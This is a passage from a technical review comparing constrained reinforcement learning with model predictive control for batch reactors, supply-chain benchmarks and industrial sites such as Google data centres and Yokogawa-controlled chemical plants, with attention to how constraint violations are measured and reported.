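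| Training model | Target for the lower bound | Within all limits without margins | With margins | Change in product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known equations with random parameters | 99% | 51% | 100% | 0.167 to 0.163 |
| Statistical model fitted to data | 95% | 24% | 97% | 0.171 to 0.153 |

Each percentage comes from 1,000 simulated batches. The margins reduced the amount of product by about 2% with known equations and by more than 10% with the fitted model, even though the target was lower with the fitted model. The researchers fitted that model to only eight simulated batches, which may explain part of the difference. They also changed the type of disturbance and the form of the penalty, so it is impossible to tell from these results how much of the loss came from the lack of data.

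### Margins for a model that may be wrong

Mowbray, Petsagkourakis and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control*, criticised earlier RL methods that use margins for ignoring the difference between the training model and the plant. An RL algorithm tries many actions in its training model and keeps those with high returns, so it may settle on actions that look good only because of errors in the model.

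Their test process produces lutein, a pigment, from microalgae. The controller sets light and nitrate once a day for six days. The constraints are a maximum biomass concentration, a minimum nitrate concentration, and a maximum ratio of lutein to biomass. They simulated 32 batches with varied settings and fitted a Gaussian process to the results, the statistical model with error ranges that Goodall also uses. They then trained the policy on this model instead of on the equations.

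The error range affects training in two ways. The reward includes a charge for entering states where the model is uncertain. If none of the 32 batches combined strong light with scarce nitrate, for example, the error range there is wide and the policy has a reason to stay away. The error range also sets the margins. For a limit that may fail with probability ι, the margin is

b = ξ · √((1 − ι)/ι) · σ

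where σ is the standard deviation of the limited quantity in the model's prediction and ξ is an adjustable factor between 0 and 1. The square root comes from Cantelli's inequality, which holds for every distribution with that standard deviation, however oddly shaped.

An inequality this general requires wide margins. Mowbray and colleagues wanted all three limits to hold together in 99.9% of batches, so they allowed each one a failure probability of 0.00033. The square root is then about 55, so the margin is 55 standard deviations, compared with 3.4 for a normal distribution. In the temperature example, a standard deviation of 4 K would give a margin of 220 K, and the reactor would have to peak at 200 K, far below the freezing point of water. The factor ξ makes the method usable by shrinking the margin, but the inequality then no longer guarantees the failure probability, and the only remaining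 evidence that the limits hold comes from simulated runs.

In 500 runs on the original equations with random parameters, every batch stayed within all three limits. The average score was 15.23, close to the 15.29 that the fitted model predicted. This is a good result for a model based on 32 batches, but the test is too small to confirm the 99.9% target. A policy that violated a limit in one batch out of 1,000 would complete 500 runs without a violation 61% of the time. With 99% confidence, the test shows only that at least 99.1% of batches stay within the limits. Confirming 99.9% at the same confidence would take about 4,600 runs without a violation.

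Fixed schedules of light and nitrate, calculated from the equations with average parameters, scored between 16.6 and 16.7 but stayed within the limits in only 5 to 7% of runs. The margins therefore lowered the score by about 8%. Surprisingly, the learned policy chose almost the same light and nitrate settings in every run, so it hardly reacted to the state. A fixed schedule with suitable margins might have done nearly as well, but the study did not test one.

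Mowbray and colleagues warn that the RL policy may do worse if a batch starts in a state unlike those in training. An engineer can recalibrate an MPC model with new measurements during operation, but Mowbray and colleagues left updating the RL policy online to future work.

#### Tightening the problem gradually

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Optimization under Uncertainty* also notes that a fixed penalty is hard to choose, so another approach is to change the penalty during training. Mowbray and colleagues mention a method for hard limits that uses a dynamic penalty, which changes slowly to keep learning stable.

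For example, suppose each kelvin above a 420 K limit brings $5 of extra product. A penalty that starts at $1 per kelvin and slowly rises lets the agent learn which feed rates are profitable. Once the penalty passes $5, the best policy keeps the temperature within the limit. The penalty has to rise slowly because each increase makes the critic's earlier estimates out of date.

Pan and colleagues similarly changed the limits themselves, loosening the nitrate limit by 500 mg per litre early in training and then shrinking this allowance after every round. Neither technique protects against a wrong model, because the learner still discovers the effect of each action from the simulator.

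### What the comparisons with nonlinear MPC measure

Pan et al. and Mowbray et al. both compared their RL methods with nonlinear MPC (NMPC), which uses a nonlinear model of the process. The RL methods stayed within the limits far more often than NMPC.

| Process | Within limits, NMPC | Within limits, RL with margins | Result, NMPC | Result, RL with margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, bioreactor | 47% | 99% | 0.168 | 0.166 |
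| Pan and colleagues, heated reactor | 34% | 91% | 714 | 532 |
| Mowbray and colleagues, lutein | 15% | 100% | 11.58 | 15.23 |

In the bioreactor and the lutein process, the RL policies had information about uncertainty that NMPC lacked. NMPC used the correct equations with average parameters and made no allowance for variation. The RL policies trained on many random versions of the process, or on a model with error ranges, and their constraint margins were based on simulated violations. NMPC planned right up to the limit, as an RL policy without a margin does, so it often violated the constraint.

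Pan and colleagues conclude that NMPC satisfies constraints only on average. That is true of the version they tested, but robust and stochastic MPC also leave margins. In the temperature example, any controller that aims for 420 K exceeds the limit in half of its batches, and any controller that aims for 410 K with the same spread exceeds it in 0.6%. These rates apply both to controllers that learned their policy and to those that calculate each action.

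The results without margins support this reading. RL violated the limits more often than NMPC in the bioreactor (82% against 53%) but less often in the heated reactor (44% against 66%). The margins made a much larger and more consistent difference than the choice between RL and NMPC.

The NMPC in the lutein study scored far below the fixed schedules, even though it used the same equations and measured the state every day. Mowbray and colleagues explain that it often found no feasible plan and had to switch to a backup problem that minimised violations. Its light and nitrate settings also varied widely, and the score includes a penalty for changing them. A better-designed backup problem might have closed much of the gap.

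Mowbray and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark does not represent the best available MPC and that they cannot separate the benefit of RL from the benefit of modelling the uncertainty, though they believe both contributed. A fairer test would give stochastic MPC the same Gaussian process and target probability.

In the heated reactor, RL chose an action in 0.03 seconds and NMPC in 0.4 seconds, but this difference did not matter either, because decisions were 24 minutes apart.

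### Learning a recipe instead of every move

More recent work has tried to make the learning problem smaller. Most batch plants follow a *recipe*, an expert-designed sequence of phases such as filling the vessel, holding it at a temperature and letting the reaction finish. Simple controllers keep temperatures and flows close to the recipe's values. In *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control*, Brandner and Lucia (2025) kept this structure and used RL only to choose its numerical parameters.

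The simulated industrial reactor turns a monomer into a polymer. Its recipe has three phases and 14 parameters, including how fast the feed increases, the target temperature in each phase, how strongly the temperature controller reacts, and the total mass at which the first phase ends. The policy sets the parameters for each phase using the reactor's current state, and the simulator then runs the whole phase. One of the limits applies to the adiabatic temperature, which is the temperature the contents would reach if the cooling failed and the remaining monomer reacted. The policy therefore has to avoid states that would become dangerous if the cooling failed, even when the reactor is currently cool enough.

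A policy that controls the reactor directly makes far more decisions. The study's NMPC acts every 30 seconds, or 600 times in five hours. At that rate, a violation near the end of a run could result from any of hundreds of earlier actions, whereas the recipe has 14. The recipe's structure also prevents many bad policies, since even an untrained policy fills the vessel and controls its temperature in a sensible order.

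Brandner and Lucia trained 288 versions of direct RL, with different algorithms, settings and rewards. Only 58 finished all 50 test batches, meaning they converted 99% of the monomer within five hours. Of those, only two violated limits in fewer than 5% of the states they visited. The better of the two did so in 1.54% of states and was slower than a recipe the researchers had tuned by hand. For each of three rewards, the best recipe policy finished more than an hour earlier on average than the hand-tuned recipe and never violated a limit.

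The figure of 1.54% counts states instead of batches, which makes it look better than the results of Pan and colleagues without margins. Direct RL averaged 6.3 violations per batch with a standard deviation of about 2, so nearly every batch probably violated a limit at some point. The direct policies learned about limits only through a large penalty in the reward, and the comparison does not include constrained RL methods or margins, which might have helped.

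Direct RL can work on this kind of process with enough adaptation. In a study described by Bloor and colleagues, Ma and co-workers used RL to control a nonlinear semi-batch polymerisation. They added past measurements to the state to cope with delays and designed a reward for the process. Other work in the survey reduces the amount of data needed. Bloor and co-workers replaced the critic's neural network with a Gaussian process fitted to a small, varied selection of the data. This method learned from fewer samples than a deep neural network did. Anandan and co-workers inferred a policy for crystallisation from the behaviour of an NMPC expert.

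NMPC produced the shortest batches in Brandner and Lucia's study. It used the exact model of the reactor and planned 15 minutes ahead, and they treat it as an estimate of the best possible policy. They argue for recipes because detailed models of real plants are often too complex for NMPC to optimise in time, whereas RL only needs to simulate them. This example doesn't test that argument, because NMPC could solve its optimisation problem.

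The recipe policies also used penalties, which do not guarantee that the limits hold, even though the tests had no violations. Fifty batches without a violation show, with 99% confidence, that at least 91% of batches stay within the limits. The policies also cannot influence the reactor during a phase. If the cooling weakens then, only the simple controllers respond, and they track their target temperatures without checking any limit.

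## Benchmarks that compare learned policies with optimisation

In the bioreactor and lutein studies, the RL policies had information about uncertainty that MPC lacked, so the results could not show which method was better. Researchers build benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems that anyone can run, partly to avoid this kind of mismatch.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

For a fair comparison, the learned policy and the optimisation-based controller have to run in the same simulator, with the same prices, lead times, run length and constraints, and the constraints have to be enforced in the same way. If the simulator cuts one controller's impossible orders down to feasible ones but penalises the other for placing them, the scores reflect the penalties as much as the controllers' decisions.

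It is harder to give the learned policy and the optimiser the same knowledge of demand. Suppose a shop buys goods at $3 a unit, sells them at $10 and throws away what is left at the end of the day. Demand is 10 or 30 units, with equal probability.

| What the controller knows | Order | Average profit | Share of the highest profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average demand | 20 | $90 | 64% |
| Both possible demands and their probabilities | 30 | $110 | 79% |
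| The day's actual demand | 10 or 30 | $140 | 100% |

The first controller plans for a demand of 20, as a *deterministic linear programme* does. The second plans for several possible demands, as in *stochastic programming*. It orders 30 because each unit beyond the tenth costs $3 and brings in an average of $5, since it sells half the time. The third is an *oracle*, a reference controller that is given the actual demand in advance.

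The second controller makes the best possible decision given its information and still earns only 79% of the oracle's profit. A controller can therefore earn less than the oracle because of bad decisions or because of uncertainty that no controller could remove. Comparing the first two controllers is also a misleading way to compare their algorithms, since the second has more information.

Computing time per decision belongs in the comparison too, though it matters only if a method might miss the deadline for the next action.

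### Early scores on a supply chain

Hubbs and colleagues compared PPO with two optimisation methods on their four-stage supply chain. The first optimises a fixed base-stock target for each stage. The second solves a linear programme every day for the rest of the 30-day run, assuming average demand, and applies only that day's orders. The oracle solves a linear programme with the actual demand.

| Method | Profit if unmet demand waits | Share of oracle | Profit if unmet demand is lost | Share of oracle |
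|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 546.8 | 100% | 542.7 | 100% |
| Linear programme solved every day | 508.0 | 93% | 485.4 | 89% |
| PPO | 438.8 | 80% | 409.8 | 76% |
| Fixed targets from integer programming | 388.0 | 71% | 378.5 | 70% |
| Fixed targets from a numerical search | 360.9 | 66% | 364.3 | 67% |

The linear programme received the average demand, and PPO trained on runs with the same demand distribution, so neither had much of an information advantage. The linear programme earned 16 to 18% more than PPO.

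PPO's lead over the fixed targets is less convincing, because any stock left after day 30 is worthless in this simulator. The lead times along the chain add up to 18 days, so raw material that enters after about day 12 cannot reach a customer in time. PPO, the linear programme and the oracle all let their stocks run down towards the end, while the fixed-target rules kept ordering. Hubbs and colleagues point out that empty warehouses would harm a real supply chain, which would continue after day 30. They suggest training PPO on consecutive months.

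In *Algorithmic Approaches to Inventory Management Optimization*, Perez, Hubbs and colleagues (2021) extended the simulator to networks in which lead times and production capacities differ between sites. They compared RL with a deterministic linear programme and with stochastic programming. Stochastic programming was the most profitable, and the other two methods were about equally profitable. They also observed that RL spread stock more evenly through the network, and suggested that this might help it cope with disruptions.

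### Twenty-two scenarios in one simulator

Both studies used demand with a constant average. *gym-invmgmt* (Barati and Hu, 2026) builds on the same simulator to test what happens when demand changes. Its 22 core scenarios combine two supply networks with several kinds of demand. One network is a chain of five sites, and the other has nine sites, including three factories, two distributors and a shop.

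Average demand is constant in four scenarios and changes over time in ten. Two of those ten replay a volatile month of sales of one product at a Walmart store, and the others use trends, seasons and sudden shocks. In the last eight scenarios, demand also depends on the controller's past performance. Each period with a shortage multiplies average demand by 0.90, and each period without one multiplies it by 1.01, between a floor and a ceiling. Demand therefore takes about 11 periods to recover from a single shortage, and it tends to shrink unless the controller avoids shortages in at least 91.4% of periods.

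Barati and Hu distinguish *blind* controllers, which estimate demand from past sales, from *informed* ones, which also receive information about the demand process, such as its future average. Neither kind receives the actual future demand. They trained each RL policy on one network with randomly varied demand, then tested it on all of that network's scenarios without further training. They ran every controller on each scenario with ten random seeds.

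The table shows profit as a percentage of the oracle's, averaged over scenarios.

| Method | Informed | Constant average | Changing demand | Demand falls after shortages | All 22 | Seconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic programming | yes | 97 | 99 | 89 | 95 | 7.68 |
| PPO with a transformer | yes | 74 | 77 | 71 | 75 | 0.229 |
| Ordering rule with a learned correction | yes | 87 | 68 | 73 | 73 | 0.223 |
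| Ordering rule (echelon base-stock) | yes | 88 | 67 | 71 | 72 | 0.054 |
| Stochastic programming | no | 92 | 61 | 58 | 66 | 10.28 |
| Deterministic linear programme | yes | 80 | 50 | 58 | 58 | 1.00 |
| Imitation of an expert | no | 95 | 33 | 59 | 53 | 0.273 |
| Soft actor-critic (SAC) | yes | −13 | 35 | 73 | 40 | 0.135 |

Informed stochastic programming was the best method without perfect foresight. At every step, it samples possible demand paths around the forecast, arranges them in a tree, and chooses the orders with the best average result over the tree. Orders may differ between branches only after the demand that separates those branches has occurred. The deterministic programme uses the same forecast but plans for a single path. It scored 37 percentage points lower, so most of the benefit came from considering several futures.

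The best learned policy was PPO with a *transformer*, a type of neural network that here treats each site as a separate input and learns how the sites affect one another. It reached 75%, which was 20 points below stochastic programming with the same access to forecasts. Blind stochastic programming reached 66%, but comparing the two would be unfair because PPO was informed.

The 20-point lead almost disappears without forecasts, so a company with poor forecasts should not expect it. The stochastic programme scored only 66% without forecasts. A related transformer policy that also receives the last few observations scored 63% with forecasts, and its score without them differed by only about a point.

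#### How stable the scores are

The average combines very different results for different kinds of demand. When average demand was constant, PPO with a transformer scored lower than the deterministic programme and all the ordering rules, including blind ones. In the earlier tests by Hubbs and colleagues, PPO also did worse than the linear programme, but it beat the fixed-target rules. In *gym-invmgmt*, PPO with a transformer beat the deterministic programme only when demand changed or reacted to shortages. The imitation policy, by contrast, almost matched the oracle's profit when average demand was constant but earned only a third of it when demand changed.

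Informed stochastic programming also varied least, with a standard deviation of 5 points across scenarios, compared with 12 for PPO with a transformer and 49 for SAC. SAC did 20 points worse with demand information than without it, which is hard to explain as a property of the algorithm. Barati and Hu attribute it to unstable training, mainly on the five-site chain. They trained many of the policies only once per network, so a score may partly reflect luck in training. For the same reason, the 3-point difference between PPO with a transformer and the informed ordering rule is weak evidence that PPO is better.

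#### What the extra speed is worth

Each run has 30 decisions, so informed stochastic programming takes about a quarter of a second per decision and PPO with a transformer takes about 8 milliseconds. This difference does not matter for one network that orders daily. If 250,000 products each had such a network, a single computer would need about 18 hours a day for stochastic programming and about half an hour for PPO.

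The trained policy also has to earn back its training time. Barati and Hu calculate the computing cost per run as

C_train / N + C_infer

where C_train is the cost of training, N is the number of runs that use the policy, and C_infer is the cost of computing the decisions in one run. They do not give exact training times because some logs were missing. If training took ten hours, PPO would save computing time only after about 4,800 runs. That is 400 years of monthly runs for a single product but less than a month for 5,000 products. The informed ordering rule is four times faster than PPO and needs no training at all.

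### Profit under limits that no policy can break

These scores contain almost no information about whether a policy respects constraints, because the simulator corrects every order before carrying it out:

filled order = min(max(request, 0), available supply)

Available supply depends on the supplier's stock and, for a factory, on its remaining production capacity. This is the same cap as in the supply chain of Hubbs and colleagues, but without their charge for the unfilled part of an order.

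This is a reasonable way to compare profit when the equipment or the ordering software enforces the limits anyway. A policy that depends on the correction could still cause problems elsewhere. For example, a real distributor might keep the unfilled part of an order open and deliver it over the following weeks, when the shop may have no room for it. This problem cannot arise in the simulator because, like the earlier one, it sets no upper limit on stock.

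The simulator records the original requests, so a benchmark could report how often the simulator reduced an order and by how much, but Barati and Hu's main results cover profit and computing time. They found a different hidden failure when they moved a trained policy to four networks it had never seen. The policy earned 41 to 84% of the profit of a simple ordering rule, which on its own would have looked like a partial success, but it did not reliably send goods to the new shops.

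### Counting violations in nine planning problems

*SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of nine problems from supply chains, chemical production and power systems. In each problem, the simulator adds up a measure of constraint violation over the run, separately from the reward, so constrained RL algorithms can use the benchmark directly.

Their power-system planning task shows why the separation matters. An optimisation solver that enforced every limit found a best possible reward of −268. An RL policy achieved a higher reward, −19, only because it broke the limits, as the plan that overfills warehouse A does. Its violation cost was 689,140.

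Ramanujam and colleagues tested eight algorithms, including CPO and TRPOLag, which combines TRPO with a learned multiplier. FOCOPS comes from *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* and replaces CPO's optimisation step with a simpler formula. OnCRPO raises the reward while violations are within the limit and reduces violations when they exceed it. P3O uses a penalty that grows while violations exceed the limit. DDPGLag and SACLag also use learned multipliers, and SACPID adjusts its penalty with a PID controller, the type of feedback controller used to regulate valves.

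Two of the nine problems have two versions each, which makes 11 tasks. The table gives the number of algorithms whose violation cost was at most 25 in tests after training.

| Task | Algorithms with a cost of at most 25 | Lowest cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering in a supply network | 8 of 8 | 0 |
| Running a power grid with batteries | 6 | 0.02 |
| Switching generators on and off, without a network | 5 | 0 |
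| Switching generators on and off, with a network | 5 | 0 |
| Planning new power stations and lines | 4 | 0 |
| Maintaining compressors, with randomness | 2 | 7.88 |
| Maintaining compressors, without randomness | 1 | 19.85 |
| Scheduling a batch plant (two tasks) | 0 in both | 71 in both |
| Blending liquids | 0 | 180 |
| Running an air separation plant | 0 | 11,748 |

TRPOLag met the threshold in seven tasks, CPO in six, OnCRPO and FOCOPS in five, P3O in four, and SACLag in two. SACPID and DDPGLag met it only in the supply network. The weakest three all learn from stored experience, much of which comes from older versions of the policy. Ramanujam and colleagues suggest that this makes the algorithms' estimates of violations less reliable for the current policy.

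#### An easy inventory task

The supply network was easy mainly because its limits were loose. Goods arrive one period after the order, so mistakes have little time to build up. Violations of the limits on stock and goods in transit were close to zero for every algorithm. The algorithms mostly had to learn the permitted order size, which is an action constraint.

OnCRPO and SACLag both stayed within those limits, but OnCRPO earned 7,599 and SACLag lost 14,387, against a best possible reward of 11,266. A simple rule that orders a fixed quantity whenever stock in hand and in transit falls to a set level earned 10,949, which is 44% more than OnCRPO, the best RL policy. Ramanujam and colleagues report only the rewards for this rule, so it is unclear whether it met the same limits.

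#### Why the algorithms failed elsewhere

The blending task forbids liquid from entering and leaving a tank at the same time. For example, a tank may take in 10 litres or release 10, but the midpoint between these actions, 5 litres in and 5 out, breaks the rule. A neural network that learns by small adjustments may have to pass through this forbidden midpoint to get from one permitted action to the other. Ramanujam and colleagues think such gaps between permitted actions may explain why rewards and violations kept rising and falling during training.

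During training, CPO, TRPOLag and OnCRPO eliminated violations of the tanks' stock limits, but their violations of the rule on simultaneous flow increased substantially. All three ended with a reward close to zero, out of a possible 1,800.

In the batch plant, a reactor is unavailable until its current batch is finished, and a task can't start without enough material from earlier ones. The simulator cancels or reduces an impossible batch, as *gym-invmgmt* reduces an impossible order, but it adds the size of the correction to the violation cost. In one of the two versions, every learned policy had a negative reward, while the solver achieved 364. The policies could see all future demand, so uncertainty does not explain their failure.

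Training for that version took 7 to 21 minutes, compared with roughly 4 to 9 hours for the generator task without a network. Ramanujam and colleagues describe learning there as slow, so longer training might have helped. The result suggests that these problems are hard to solve with standard settings, but it is weaker evidence that the algorithms cannot solve them.

Of the benchmarks, the air separation plant most resembles the overflowing warehouse. It produces liquid nitrogen, oxygen and argon every hour but ships them only once a day, and its tanks have limited capacity. At first, policies produced too much and overfilled the tanks. After learning to produce less, some missed deliveries instead.

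CPO, TRPOLag and OnCRPO had the fewest overflows during training, but in later tests CPO had a cost of 25,563, more than twice the 11,748 of FOCOPS. This may be partly because the training graphs show the number of violations, while the cost measures how much product exceeds the tank's capacity or is missing from a delivery. The costs of CPO and TRPOLag also changed considerably between training and testing.

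### Where rankings mislead

A single ranking has to combine reward and violations somehow, and the choice can decide the winner. In the compressor task without randomness, FOCOPS had a reward of −1,143 and a violation cost of 616, while TRPOLag had −1,273 and 20. If each unit of violation subtracts w from the score, the two are equal when

1,143 + 616w = 1,273 + 20w

which gives w of about 0.22. FOCOPS wins at any lower weight and TRPOLag at any higher one. Ramanujam and colleagues partly avoid the problem by also listing every algorithm that no other beats on both measures. TRPOLag appears most often on those lists in their main comparison, but no algorithm is best everywhere.

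The violation costs are not comparable between tasks either. In the batch plant, stock outside its limits adds 1 to the cost, however far outside them it is. In the compressor task, interrupting a repair adds an amount that grows exponentially with the days of repair left, so an interruption with three days left adds more than seven times as much as one with one day left. A cost of 25 may therefore mean many small faults in one task and a single serious fault in another.

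Neither benchmark directly compares how well RL and MPC satisfy constraints. *gym-invmgmt* tests optimisation and RL under similar conditions, but its simulator prevents violations. *SafeOR-Gym* allows policies to violate the limits, but it uses optimisation mainly as a reference for the best possible reward. The optimiser does not have to control a process with an inaccurate model, which is where MPC itself exceeds limits. A suitable test would give both controllers the same imperfect model and forecasts, apply their actions to the simulated process without correction, and record how often and by how much each controller exceeds each limit.

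Bloor and co-workers released *PC-Gym*, a benchmark for reactors and similar processes, in 2024. Ramanujam and colleagues describe it as a set of realistic chemical processes with disturbances and operating limits but no discrete decisions. As in the batch studies, the value of comparing RL with nonlinear MPC on such processes depends on whether MPC has the exact process equations and whether it keeps a margin from the constraints. A ranking that labels every version "nonlinear MPC" would hide these differences.

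Most benchmarks also use too few test runs to reveal rare violations. Ramanujam and colleagues averaged their results over ten runs. If a task has no randomness, ten runs of a fixed policy give little more information than one. If it has randomness, ten runs without a violation show with 99% confidence only that at least 63% of runs stay within the limits.

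## Learning controllers at operating sites

Several companies have used learning controllers to run real equipment, where the model is never exact and nobody can restart a run that goes wrong. The best-documented cases are data-centre cooling at Google, cooling at two commercial sites, a distillation column in Japan and a gas plant in Saudi Arabia. In almost every case, the companies that built or operated the controller wrote the report.

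### A learned model on a server floor

*Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues, 2018) describes a test on the server floor of a large Google data centre, where dozens of air handling units blow cooled air past the racks. MPC jointly controlled the fans and water valves of all the units. The aim was to keep air temperature and pressure close to their upper bounds without exceeding them.

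The controller started without a model of the floor. For three hours it changed every fan and valve at random, within a range that past records suggested was safe and by a limited amount every 30 seconds. It used the results to fit a linear model

sₜ = A₁sₜ₋₁ + … + A₅sₜ₋₅ + B₁aₜ₋₁ + … + B₅aₜ₋₅ + Cdₜ₋₁

where s contains the temperatures and pressures, a the fan speeds and valve openings, and d disturbances such as the servers' power use. The controller then used this model to plan again every 30 seconds.

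The optimisation had hard limits on the fans and valves but none on temperature or pressure. Its objective only penalised the squared distance of temperature and pressure from a target. As with the squared penalty for overflow in warehouse A, the controller may settle slightly above the target because that saves fan power and water. MPC in practice therefore does not always include state constraints, and an engineer who uses this form of it has to set the target some way below the real limit.

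Lazic and colleagues compared one day of MPC with a week under the existing PID controllers. Both kept temperature and pressure near their targets in about 74% of the data. With the same kind of temperature target as the PID controllers, MPC cost 6% less to run. A version that directly controlled the air temperature at the racks cost 9% less, partly because it could run slightly warmer. Lazic and colleagues say longer experiments are needed to measure the savings precisely, and they do not count how often a temperature exceeded its upper bound.

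The researchers also fitted a model to a week of records from the PID controllers, 56 times as much data as the three hours of exploration. MPC with this model stayed near its targets in 77% of the data, compared with 86% for the model fitted to the exploration data, and cost 7% more. The PID controllers had kept conditions so steady that their records, which are the kind offline RL depends on, contained little information about the effect of a fan or a valve.

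### Direct control of data-centre cooling

In *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, Gamble and Gao (2018) describe a separate system that controls cooling at several Google data centres. From 2016, it recommended actions for operators to carry out by hand. Operators found this too laborious, so Google let the system act directly.

Every five minutes, neural networks in Google's data centre cooling system predict how possible actions would affect energy use and temperature. The program discards actions whose predicted effects are uncertain and checks the rest against the operators' list of limits. The data centre's own control system then checks the chosen action again. If a violation still happens, the system automatically switches to a neutral state. Operators can also take over at any time, which returns the cooling to the older rules. Google deliberately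 kept the system within a narrow operating range, giving up some possible savings.

Gamble and Gao report that the improvement in cooling efficiency grew from 12% to about 30% over nine months. They measure this improvement against performance before the system took control, so changes in weather, equipment or server load could account for part of the gain. They give no figures for violations or for how often the fallback took over.

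It is unclear whether this system uses RL. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) leaves it out of its confirmed cases because no public first-hand source establishes that the controller used RL rather than predictive control. Gamble and Gao never use the term, though later work from the same companies describes a similar algorithm as RL. Either way, the system handles constraints much as MPC does, by predicting the effect of each action and rejecting any that would break a limit.

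### Two commercial sites, on alternate days

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) gives the most detailed account. Google, its AI laboratory DeepMind, and Trane, a supplier of building-management systems, tested a controller on a university chiller plant that produces cold water for several buildings, and on a complex with shops, apartments and a clinic.

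Every five minutes, the controller chose up to 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps. It had to respect 59 limits on actions and 24 on measured quantities. Luo and colleagues guaranteed only that the controller would respect the limits on actions. They wanted a prediction model to handle the limits on measured quantities, because building managers found it very hard to name a penalty for each violation and no method could guarantee future measurements.

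The model was an ensemble of ten neural networks, which the program retrained every day on data from the site. For each possible action, the networks predicted energy use and the highest or lowest value that each limited quantity would reach in the next 15 minutes. Pan and colleagues used the same idea of predicting the worst moment in their simulated reactors. The program examined up to 100,000 permitted actions and, for an upper limit u, kept only those with

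μ + σ ≤ u

where μ is the average prediction and σ the standard deviation between the networks. Suppose the limit on a water temperature is 45 °F and the average prediction is 44.3 °F. With a σ of 0.5 the action stays in the list, and with a σ of 1 it drops out. However, σ measures only how much the networks disagree. Ten networks trained on the same data can agree on a wrong answer, so this margin does not correspond to a stated probability.

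The program usually chose the remaining action with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty for uncertainty. In 5% of decisions it explored, but only among actions that had passed the same checks. Exploration was necessary because the old rules had used many of the same settings throughout, and networks trained on those records often made predictions that did not depend on the actions at all. Luo and colleagues eventually trained only on data from the learned controller, although they had about ten times as much from the rules.

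#### Limits that nobody had written down

Building managers could easily judge whether a situation was acceptable, but they had never had to list every limit in advance. Some of the limits they wrote for the project contradicted one another and left no permitted action. Others forbade actions that were routine under the old rules. Luo and colleagues spent a lot of time with Trane relaxing such limits.

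The 15-minute forecast was also too short for deciding how many chillers to run. To avoid wear, no chiller could switch on and off more than once every two hours, so turning one off required knowing whether the others could meet cooling demand for that long. This is the same problem as a planning horizon shorter than the lead time. Luo and colleagues solved it by using hand-written rules for that decision.

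The building's own control system could change any action before it reached the equipment. If the learned controller found no permitted action, or exceeded a limit by more than a set tolerance, the old rules took over automatically. Either company could also switch off the learned controller, and Trane then had to turn it back on by hand.

#### Energy savings and violations

Each test lasted three months. The learned controller and the old rules ran on alternate days, and Luo and colleagues compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. This method gives much stronger evidence than a comparison with the previous year. The learned controller used 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the complex, even though engineers had tuned the old rules beforehand. It saved less in hot weather with high demand, when the equipment ran near capacity and the controller had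 fewer choices.

Luo and colleagues show results for one of the two sites, where the learned controller met the limits on measured quantities about as often as the old rules did. Some of those limits were too tight for either controller to meet. Although the violation rates were similar, the violations may have differed in size.

The analysis also leaves out the two hours after each change of controller, so that one controller's decisions do not affect the other's results. This makes sense for the planned daily changes. But if the same rule applied when the learned controller was replaced because of a violation, the comparison would omit the hours in which its mistakes had their largest effects. The paper does not report how often such replacements happened.

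A faulty sensor can also hide a violation. In one case, a chiller's sensor read 2 °F higher than the sensor in the shared supply pipe, where the limit was 45 °F. The controller learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, which still gave a reading of 45 °F in the pipe. Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement, which it was if the chiller's sensor was wrong. But if the pipe's sensor was wrong, the water was 2 °F too warm and the records showed no violation. MPC would make the same mistake if it used the pipe's sensor to correct its predictions.

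### Valves that operators used to set by hand

A distillation column separates liquids by their boiling points. In early 2022, an RL policy controlled part of a column at a JSR chemical plant in Japan. Yokogawa, the industrial control systems maker that supplied the policy, says the policy had to keep the liquid at an appropriate level and the product within specification while using as much waste heat as possible (Yokogawa, 2022). The liquid level is the limit at these sites most like a warehouse's capacity, because liquid accumulates whenever more flows in than out.

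Operators had previously set these valves by hand. According to Yokogawa, neither PID control nor *advanced process control*, its term for model-based methods such as MPC, could automate the task. The company built a simulator from the plant's design data and trained the policy in it. Engineers then checked the policy against live data and past records, including records of plant problems, while experienced operators judged its instructions. The policy moved real valves only after these checks. The plant's interlocks, which block an operation unless certain conditions hold, stayed in place, along with its emergency shutdown equipment and a plan for failures of the AI system.

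Yokogawa describes no separate state constraint in the learning algorithm. In the company's later announcement, Professor Takamitsu Matsubara, whose institute helped develop the algorithm, attributes the policy's reliability to process knowledge in the reward. The policy therefore probably learned about level and quality through the reward, while the existing safety equipment enforced the hard limits.

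The first test ran for 35 consecutive days. Yokogawa says that every product met its specification and that operators basically only had to watch. The test resumed after a maintenance shutdown, and Yokogawa (2023) announced that ENEOS Materials, the plant's new owner, had formally adopted the policy after almost a year of operation. The policy kept working after changes to the plant during the shutdown, and outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C over the year. The company reports 40% less steam than under manual control, counting only the steam used to maintain the liquid level.

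According to the announcement, "no problems were observed", but it includes no record of the liquid level, alarms, interlock trips or operator interventions. The comparison with manual control also cannot show how the policy would perform against a well-designed MPC. The company that sells the alternative is the source of the claim that model-based control could not do the job.

#### From one column to a standard product

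Yokogawa (2025) reported that several RL agents were controlling the acid gas removal unit at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant. Such a unit washes unwanted gases out of natural gas with an amine solution. The company again trained the agents in a simulator, kept the plant's safety functions and introduced the agents in three phases. In early results, the unit used 10 to 15% less amine and steam and about 5% less power. A detailed evaluation was still under way, and the announcement does not include the length of the test or a count of violations.

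According to *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant*, in the trade magazine Engineer Live, the simulations tested how the agents behaved near their limits. The article also says the algorithm needs no predefined models, although the project began with a detailed simulator.

In November 2026, Yokogawa (2026) began selling a version of its control system with AI functions as standard. Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026) reports that the learned policy runs in the same plant controller as ordinary feedback loops. AI agents wrote that article and the site published it without human review, so its technical details need confirmation. The launch may lead to many more deployments, but it adds no evidence about constraint violations.

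### How much a safe record can prove

| Site | Length of test | Comparison | Published information on violations |
|---|---|---|---|
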